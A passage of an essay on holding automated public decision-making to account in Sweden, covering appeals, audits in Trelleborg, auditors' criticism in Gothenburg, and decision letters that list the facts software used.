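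As Justice Sohlberg pointed out about Ramat Gan, however, the people with the fewest resources are the least likely to discover an error and appeal. Suppose a program decides 10,000 cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If one in twenty of the 100 people affected appeals, the courts see five errors and the other 95 people live with the result. The same objection applies to human decisions, but a program can repeat one mistake far more often before anyone complains.

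Audits can do better because they don't depend on complaints. An audit of one case in ten would include about ten of the 100 errors, and if they had a common cause, the authority could then search for the rest. But the audit has to check for the right errors. Trelleborg normally checked every tenth application to verify what applicants had reported about themselves. Such a check can catch someone who has concealed income, but it is unlikely to find a person who was entitled to more and didn't know what to ask for.

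Elections, too, protect some groups better than others. Hundreds of angry parents can threaten a school committee's majority, while people on social assistance are fewer, poorer and easier to ignore. Gothenburg's auditors gave the responsible politicians their most severe criticism but still recommended discharging them from liability, so an institution can accept responsibility with few consequences for the people in it.

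Automated letters could meet part of the reply without putting an official back in every case. They could state that software made the decision and list the facts it used, such as the rent, the income or the distance to school. Few parents can read 136,000 lines of code, but a parent in Majorna who read that a school across the river was "0.8 km away" would have seen the error at once. Swedish law already requires reasons that identify the decisive circumstances, so this would be a modest addition. It would help much less when a relevant fact is missing. A list of income and expenses would look correct to a woman who had told nobody about violence at home, and she would be more likely to mention it to a caseworker who asked.
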